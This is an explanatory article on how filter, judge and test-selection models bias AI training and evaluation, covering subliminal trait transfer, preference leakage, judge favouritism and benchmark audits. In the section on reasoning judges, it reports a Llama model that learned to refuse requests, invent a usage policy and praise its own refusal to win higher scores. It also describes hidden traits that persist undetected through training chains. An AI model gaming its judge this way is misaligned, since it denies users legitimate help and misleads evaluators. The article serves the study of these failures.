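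Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed hints of the trait. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points.

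Whether the two models must be related is not fully settled. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, if both started from the same model. In their experiments, traits passed between models only if their starting models were the same or behaved very similarly. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural language carried a trait between different architectures. A shared starting model makes transmission easier, particularly through numbers, but using models from different families doesn't rule it out.

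The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. The rank sets the size of this addition. In open models, transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, a student said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

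Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to transmit traits reliably, but a change of prompt can hide a trait without removing it. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen models. Each generation started from the original model and was trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teacher to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. Without the usual system prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with them. The researchers chose two of the three original teachers because many of their outputs passed the number filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

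Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 75% of cases the student's preference increased more for another answer than for the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) present a new way to detect a trait without knowing what it is. One teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and they train a copy of the same model on each. They then look for a change in the parameters that is nearly the same in every copy. Suppose training on three datasets moves the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 toward a trait, and by 1, 3 and 5 toward a coding skill. The average change is larger for the skill, but dividing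 each average by the variance of the changes gives 150 for the trait and about 1.1 for the skill.

Exaggerating the identified change made the model mention the hidden animal in unrelated answers, and removing the change suppressed the model's preference for that animal with little effect on the tasks. The method always finds some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method would also miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others.

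All of these students imitated text the teacher had written. In RLVR, a model learns from its own attempts, so a filter that only keeps or drops problems has much less opportunity to pass on a trait. It may still pass one on, since Zhao and Zhong cite evidence that selecting data can transmit traits. The risk is probably greatest when a related filter writes the solutions a model imitates before reinforcement learning.

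### The case for a related filter

A related model may be better at predicting which wrong keys will mislead the trained model. GURU's weaker filter model, for example, was a close relative of the model that Cheng and colleagues trained, so the two probably shared many of the mistakes that comparing pass rates exposed. Those shared mistakes were useful here because a stronger model provided a comparison, without which the weaker model would have confirmed the wrong keys.

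Feng and colleagues also found an advantage for a closely related filter when training on summaries. Llama 2 selected better training data from its own summaries than the stronger Llama 3 did. But both filters were Llama models, and neither had to detect wrong answers. There seems to be no direct test of whether related filters predict a trained model's mistakes better than equally accurate unrelated ones.

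Before choosing a filter, a developer can run a small version of that test on problems whose answer keys people have found to be wrong. The trained model attempts each problem, and the developer selects those on which it sometimes earns the reward. The best filter, whichever family it comes from, removes the most of these flawed problems while keeping sound problems of similar difficulty.

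## Can a filter related to the judge inflate the score?

A filter from the trained model's family can leave harmful errors in the data, which makes the model worse. A filter from the judge's family might instead make the model look better than it is. This could happen in three steps:

1. The filter keeps more of the samples that have features it favours, such as a confident tone or a certain layout.
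2. The model learns those features from the remaining samples.
3. A judge related to the filter favours the same features, so it gives the model a higher score than an unrelated judge would.

The size of the effect depends largely on what the filter selects and how the model learns from it.

### What a filter can pass on without writing anything

Suppose a model is trained to imitate a set of answers, 30% of which use bullet points. The filter keeps 80% of the answers with bullet points and 60% of the others. Bullet points then appear in 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or 36%, of the remaining answers. If the trained model copies this share, and bullet points raise an answer's chance of winning a comparison by 10 percentage points, the model's win rate rises by only about 0.6 points. If the filter model had written all the answers and used bullet points in 90% of them, the win rate would rise by 6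 points.

Filtering preference data can have a much larger effect. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers, one with bullet points and one without, and choose the bullet points half the time. The filter would choose the bullet points in 70% of pairs, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which the filter and the annotator agree. If their choices are independent, they agree on bullet points in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of pairs and on plain text in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. So 70% of the remaining labels favour bullet points, the same share as the filter's choices, even though every label came from a person. A reward model trained on these labels would score bullet points higher, and reinforcement learning would make them more common.

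In RLVR, a filter that only keeps or drops problems has much less influence on style. For example, removing most geometry problems would change what the model trains on, but probably not the tone of its answers.

### Preference leakage

The best-known evidence comes from models that wrote the training data instead of filtering it. Li and colleagues use the term preference leakage for cases where a judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data leads it to give a higher score than an equally capable, unrelated judge would.

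GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were trained on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against each other on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral copy trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the copy trained on Gemini's answers 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. The preference leakage score is based on the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own copy exceeds the two judges' average for that copy. GPT-4o's 55.1% is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%, and Gemini's 63.2% for its own copy is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the two copies are about equally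 good, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the judges' win rates for the same copy.

The table gives the average score on the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Li and colleagues added later.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
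| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The last two pairs show essentially no effect. But a score near zero means only that the two judges agree about the two copies, not that their verdicts are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama favoured the same style, both could overrate a model trained on either one's answers, and the score would still be zero.

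For the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. The score was 23.6% when the same model wrote and judged the data, and still about 20% when the writer was a model trained on the judge's answers. It fell to 8.9% with a different judge from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data by GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with a judge from an older series of the same family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The older judges were also weaker, and less consistent verdicts may have hidden part of any preference.

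The effect seems to depend largely on style. When a Qwen model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from the models trained on their data, but a small classifier identified which of the three datasets a model was trained on with 82.4% accuracy. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, instructing the judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias, but adjusting its verdicts with held-out examples lowered the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

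A small test with newer models found no preference leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on different amounts of this data and had five judges score the results, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family. Nor did any meet their criterion for favouring the source of the training data, which required a clear effect in both small models.

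This is weak evidence against leakage, because the check could only detect a preference that changed with the amount of Claude's data. Even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, which may have been enough to teach most of Claude's style. When scoring correctness and completeness, every judge also compared the answers with a reference that Claude had written, so even a GPT judge could reward resemblance to Claude.

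### When the related model only chooses

One experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to filtering. They first trained Mistral on human-written examples. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two responses to each prompt, and Mistral trained on these choices with DPO. The preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the judges had written the answers.

The smaller effect fits the idea that a model passes on less by choosing responses than by writing them. But it's unclear from the paper which model wrote the two responses, and the paper includes no significance test for this result. A third method, which only showed the model examples in its prompt, gave −2.7%, so a score of a few percent in either direction may not mean much. There seem to be few other direct tests of a related model that only selects the data.

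Selection can have a much stronger effect when it continues throughout training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's scores. They used these judges to reward other models during reinforcement learning, then had GPT-OSS-120B evaluate the trained models. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's scores began to fall.

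With small judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave also rose, but through a trick rather than better answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy prohibiting it, and assess its own refusal as appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model and the default judge for the second version of Arena-Hard. In creative writing, the Llama model won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

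The score can be inflated even if the judge doesn't favour its own family. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes between family preference, which is a bias of the judge, and overlap between the training and evaluation signals, which is a flaw in the experiment. Such overlap can let a model learn to exploit its evaluator's particular errors. The model has much less opportunity to do this with an ordinary filter, because the filter selects once from existing samples and does not reward new attempts.

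### How to tell favouritism from quality

A judge may score its own family highest because it favors that family or because that family gives the best answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using four open model families. For 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, and no model judged its own answers.

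A judge's favouritism can be measured by comparing its support for its own family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, which is 16 points less than it gave Qwen's, but this larger difference overstates favouritism because it ignores the other judges' support for Qwen's answers.

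The mathematics shows why the two measures differ. Let $P(j,c)$ be the support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the general strength of the family's answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Each judge's support averages 0.5 over the four families, because one answer's gain is the other's loss. If judge $f$ gives its own family $b_f + \gamma_{ff}$ more than 0.5, it must give the other three an average of one third of that amount less than 0.5. The obvious measure is therefore

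$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

which mixes strength with favouritism. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. The strength $b_f$ then cancels out, leaving $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Favouritism (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
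| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The obvious measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of each family's answers. It made the Yi judge look unbiased because Yi's weak answers hid its favouritism. With the corrected measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

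Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the related judges were detecting real differences in quality that the other judges missed. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 comparisons. Adding these verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect (0.370 log-odds without them, 0.382 with them). However, the annotators agreed only moderately, so smaller differences in quality could remain unaccounted for.

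The judges may favour their own family partly because its text is more predictable to them. On average, a judge gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in text from its own family and 0.25 in text from the others. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Predictability may not be the cause, since some other property could make text both more predictable and more likely to be preferred. But the result suggests that the riskiest filters are those that keep the text to which they assign the highest probability, as the Llama models did when Feng and colleagues had them select summaries.

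The average of 6.7 points may be too low, because the judges were inconsistent. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers was reversed. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes any family preference in them. Among the consistent verdicts, the effect was 21.1 points, but certain judges produced a disproportionate share of those verdicts, and easier comparisons may be overrepresented. The study tested only older open models and included no tasks with checkable answers.

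The same method could test a filter. A developer would train one model on data filtered by Claude and another on an equal amount of data filtered by GPT, then have Claude and GPT score both models. Suppose Claude gives the two models 56 and 50 points, and GPT gives them 53 and 51. The differences are 6 and 2 points, so if each judge favours the model trained on data it filtered by the same amount, the true difference is 4 points. People could rate some of the outputs to check that assumption and to detect any preference the two judges share.

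### Do all judges favour their own family?

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that some do and some don't. They had nine models from four families score one another's answers to 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer too. They then fitted an equation of this form:

$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j + \lambda_F$$

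where $a_j$ allows for a lenient or strict judge and $\beta_j$ measures how closely it follows the human scores. The bonus $\gamma_j$ applies only to the judge's own answers, and $\lambda_F$ only to answers from other models in its family. In their illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. An answer that people rate 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

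The GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified. The Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The overscoring was small, but an excess of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Awuni and colleagues did find favouritism in a Llama judge, though it was the smallest of their four effects. The two studies used different Llama versions and different kinds of verdict. Most average scores in *Play Favorites* were between 0.9 and 1, so favouritism had little room to raise them. Making a judge choose between two answers can reveal a smaller preference.

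The results for newer models are also mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. DeShong and colleagues detected no family preference in their much smaller test.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models favoured their own descriptions by 1.9 points more than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. But all five models strongly preferred text by GPT-4, choosing its product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

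If judges from different families share such a preference, a filter can inflate the score even if it is unrelated to the judge. A model trained on text that one language model rates highly would then produce text that most others also rate highly. Using a judge from another family would not reveal the problem.

A common check for judge bias is to repeat the evaluation with a second judge. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) presents a training method in which language models adapt the prompts, reward the attempts and evaluate the result. The method had the highest average score under both the original judge, GPT-5-mini, and the second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 55.1, compared with 54.2 for the closest alternative. A preference specific to GPT-5-mini is therefore unlikely to explain the method's lead, but a preference shared by both judges could.

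### Earlier cases in search and toxicity

Researchers who evaluate search engines have encountered a similar problem, because the same kind of model can both rank results and judge their relevance. Balog, Metzler and Qin (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025) compared rankings by Google's T5 and Gemini models with ideal rankings built from human relevance labels. They scored each ranking by how well it placed relevant passages in the top ten results. The maximum score was 1.

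| Ranking (2019 queries) | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal ranking from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The Gemini judge ranked the Gemini ranking first, whereas the ideal ranking came first when scored with human labels. This setup resembles filtering more closely than preference leakage does, because the rankers only selected and ordered passages that people had written. When Gemini rewrote the passages, the Gemini judge did not rate them higher.

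Part of the reversal follows from the design. The labels defined the ideal ranking, so no other ranking could beat it when scored with those labels, and the Gemini ranker and judge probably assess relevance similarly. The improvement over keyword search was 0.24 points by both measures, so the judge did not inflate it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) likewise reports that reordering results with the judge model improved them according to human labels. A related judge can therefore detect a real improvement and still rank the wrong system first.

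Welbl and colleagues described a similar problem with toxicity in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They used one automatic classifier, Perspective API, both to filter training text and to measure the toxicity of the trained model's outputs. Filtering lowered the measured toxicity, but after strong interventions, people often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high toxicity ratings. As the classifier removed the toxicity it could recognise, false alarms probably made up more of those ratings, so its score became a poorer guide to further progress.

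### Which evaluations are exposed

The risk is greatest when a judge chooses between open-ended answers, because tone, layout and length can affect the choice. Li and colleagues found the most leakage on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, and the least in mathematics. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), the models used for data and for judging are typically closely related in alignment work, since developers often use the same off-the-shelf model or an earlier version of their own.

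They also looked for the effect on a public leaderboard. Vicuna, a family of models trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. But this average covers only three Vicuna models, and the two leaderboards differ in more ways than who judges.

An answer key limits favouritism but may not remove it if a language model does the grading. In *League of LLMs* (2025), eight models wrote mathematics and programming questions with reference answers and graded one another. OpenAI's models gave higher scores within their own family, with a reported difference of 9. Some of that difference may reflect better answers. The programming grades also covered readability and code structure, which are more open to preference than correctness is.

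To reduce the risk in open-ended evaluations, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends using several judges and excluding the vote of any judge related to the system under test. When the training data has been filtered, judges related to the filter should be excluded too. Some human ratings are still necessary because even unrelated judges can prefer the same kind of text.

Scores computed by a program, such as those on AIME and SWE-bench, don't have this problem. Claude and GPT audited the SWE-Gym training tasks, but the trained model could not gain points by writing like either of them. The tests can still be wrong, and a model may have helped choose the benchmark's tasks, but neither problem depends on which writing style a judge prefers.

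## What happens when the test set is filtered by a model?

A test score can be misleading when a model helped choose the questions, even if a program grades every answer correctly. To clean a test, developers may drop the questions that a filter model gets wrong, because many of them may be faulty. To make a test harder, they may keep only those questions. Dropping them tends to raise the score of a model that shares the filter's mistakes, and keeping only them tends to lower it.

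### One filter, two opposite biases

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, all with correct answer keys. Models A and B each get 300 wrong, so both are 70% accurate. The filter model gets 200 wrong. Model A, which is related to the filter, also gets 150 of those 200 wrong, while model B gets 100 of them wrong.

If the developer drops the 200 questions, A gets 150 of the remaining 800 wrong, and B gets 200 wrong. If the developer keeps only those 200 questions, A gets 50 right and B gets 100 right.

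| Questions in the test | Model A (related to the filter) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Without the 200 the filter failed | 81.25% | 75% |
| Only the 200 the filter failed | 25% | 50% |

In general, let $f$ be the share of questions the filter fails, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the shares of those questions that A and B also fail. If A and B are equally accurate, dropping the questions puts A ahead by

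$$\frac{f\,(s_A - s_B)}{1-f}$$

and keeping only those questions puts B ahead by $s_A - s_B$. In the example, these gaps are 6.25 and 25 points. Dropping questions does less damage when the filter fails few of them. With a filter that failed only 5% of the questions, the gap would be 1.3 points.

The example assumes that A's errors correlate much more strongly with the filter's than B's do (0.49 versus 0.22). In Kohli's test of nine models, correlations within a family were only 0.047 higher than between families. With a difference that small, A would share about nine more failures with the filter than B would. Dropping the questions the filter fails would then put A ahead by 1.1 points, and keeping only those questions would put B ahead by 4.3. Either gap could still change the order of closely matched models.

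### Keeping the questions a model fails

In adversarial filtering, researchers build a test from questions that a model fails. They do this partly because models can pass some tests without the intended skill. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that the language model RoBERTa chose the right label 72% of the time from the second sentence alone, compared with about 33% for guessing.

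They removed such easy items with a method called AFLite:

1. A model trained on a small part of the data converts each item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers each learn from a random part of the items and predict the labels of the rest.
3. AFLite removes the items whose labels the classifiers predict most reliably, and then repeats the process on the remaining items.

The table shows accuracy on SNLI after filtering with three different models. ESIM is the weakest of them and RoBERTa the strongest.

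| | No filter | ESIM as filter | BERT as filter | RoBERTa as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

AFLite removed many shortcuts, since reading only the second sentence became much less useful. Models trained on filtered data also did better on some outside tests designed to expose shortcuts, with accuracy on one rising from 28.2% to 46.3%. But people's accuracy on SNLI fell by up to 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove questions that are simply easy.

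The table also shows how much a comparison between models can depend on the filter. RoBERTa's lead over BERT was 1.3 points without a filter, 9.6 points when BERT was the filter, and 5.6 points when RoBERTa was. Some of the difference may come from training, because the filter changed the training data as well as the test set.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by training each model on unfiltered data and filtering only the test set. The study used 18 models as filters on four datasets and tested all 18 on each filtered test set. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full test set, but none scored above 45% when the strongest filter was used.

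The ranking of the models changed from one filter to the next. Some of this was probably noise. With the strongest filters, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI were close to chance and within about 10 points of each other, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But when the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, almost every tested model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. Noise can't explain this pattern, which is the bias against model A in the example.

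Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in ANLI, where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two parts of ANLI written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that removing the questions a filter model answers correctly rewards new models for being different from the filter, even if they are no better. A new model can reach the top of the ranking by making fewer errors than the filter or by making different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose those different errors. Developers could exploit this by avoiding the filter's training data. The filter also removes questions about any skill it has mastered, so the test no longer covers the whole task.

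In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman adds that the scores are a poor measure of absolute ability. A model scores zero by design on a test made entirely of its own failures. The same procedure could produce a test on which a competent person scores zero, if that person sometimes makes mistakes or debatable judgements. Bowman warns that people may cite low scores as evidence that models can't do a task they mostly do well. Bowman objects only to using the method for benchmarks, and considers it promising for collecting training data and analysing how models fail.

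Developers still screen questions this way. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the system rejected the question if a model answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. From over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to expert review.

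The first models tested on HLE scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues write that these low scores are "partially by design", and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The scores were above zero partly because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. Later models are usually more capable than the screening models, but some of their lead may also come from the screening, which selected questions that the screening models failed.

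### How wrong answer keys collect in hard tests

Every model may fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions all models fail will keep both kinds. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the screening models solve 80% of the other 95 but never match a wrong key. The filtered set then has 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

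Phang and colleagues found that in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each test item, the labellers agreed less about the items that stronger filters kept. Some of these items may be truly difficult, but others are probably ambiguous or mislabelled. A comparison between two models then depends mostly on the items with the least reliable labels.

Experts reviewed HLE's questions, but many faulty ones passed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question and its answer, compared that answer with eight attempts by leading models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

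One faulty question was about a technique in which a large model checks text drafted by another model. The task was to state how often the large model accepts a draft when both models are identical. The answer key put this below 100% because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that reasoned correctly about the technique was marked wrong.

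The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Repaired, before | Repaired, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
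| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Comparing the gains on all questions with those on the repaired ones suggests that the repairs changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions. The errors had not changed the overall ranking of the models, but they had distorted the gaps between their scores. DeepSeek was 5.1 points behind Qwen before the repairs and 1.8 points behind afterwards. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

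Wrong answer keys also distort calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. HLE requires models to give their confidence in each answer, and a model that is confidently right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

### Cleaning the coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 programming tasks for flaws and keeping 500. By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of those, and progress had slowed. OpenAI then examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

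The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, and it did not audit the other 362. Most of the flaws were tests that required unstated details or checked for extra functions. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy at once. The task described only one of the bugs, but the tests checked all three fixes.

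Such tasks lower every model's score, but they don't lower all scores equally. If $b$ is the share of broken tasks, $a$ a model's accuracy on sound tasks, and $m$ its pass rate on broken ones, its score is

$$(1-b)\,a + b\,m$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks are broken. One model solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones, so it scores 76%. Another solves only 90% of the sound tasks, but it was trained on the original fixes and passes half of the broken ones. It scores 72 + 10 = 82%, which ranks it above the first model even though it is worse at programming.

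OpenAI found signs that this was happening. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

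In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter that read the tasks, tests and model attempts flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had AI agents investigate these, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately had five engineers review each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

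The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers also found more tests that were too lenient than the agents did (9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1%). If 30% of tasks are broken, the sound tasks are worth only 70 points, so at least 10 of the best model's 80.3 points came from tasks that OpenAI considered broken.

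Dan and colleagues, who developed SWE-bench Pro, responded with a second version that kept 642 tasks and discarded 89. In the final round of checks, two model-based audits flagged 200 tasks. One compared each task's instructions with its tests. The other ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and had a model decide whether each failure was caused by a flaw in the task. This second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some flaws only appear when a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

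Engineers then checked every flag and rejected some. If a requirement was missing, they added it to the instructions, and a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had to solve the revised task from the text alone. If the fault was in the tests, the engineers usually discarded the task. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. For 223 of the 391 repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so the number of repaired tasks doesn't show how many instructions were unfair.

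On the 642 tasks of the second version, the systems tested scored between 87.2% and 99.4%. One task is to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The original tests required the name "Sample" where the instructions implied "Sample.app", and no system had passed. Once the instructions specified leaving off ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

Cleaning a benchmark can also make it less useful for comparing the best models. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.3 points, or two tasks. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions, and that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Keeping only the tasks that models fail, in response, would bring back the problems of adversarial filtering.

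### Do models from the auditor's family benefit?

Both repairs used models that were later scored, so the repairs could have favoured those models. In SWE-bench Pro, the audit of Claude's and GPT's failures would have missed an unfair test that rejected only Gemini's solutions. But that audit added at most 39 tasks, and engineers reviewed all of them. The results also show no general advantage for Claude or GPT models. Claude models had both the highest and the lowest scores, and Kimi K3, which had no part in the audit, scored 97.5%, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

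HLE-Verified provides a similar check, because some of its developers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the repairs, while the other six models gained an average of 9.2, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured Qwen. This is weak evidence about filters in general, because experts made the final decisions in both projects.

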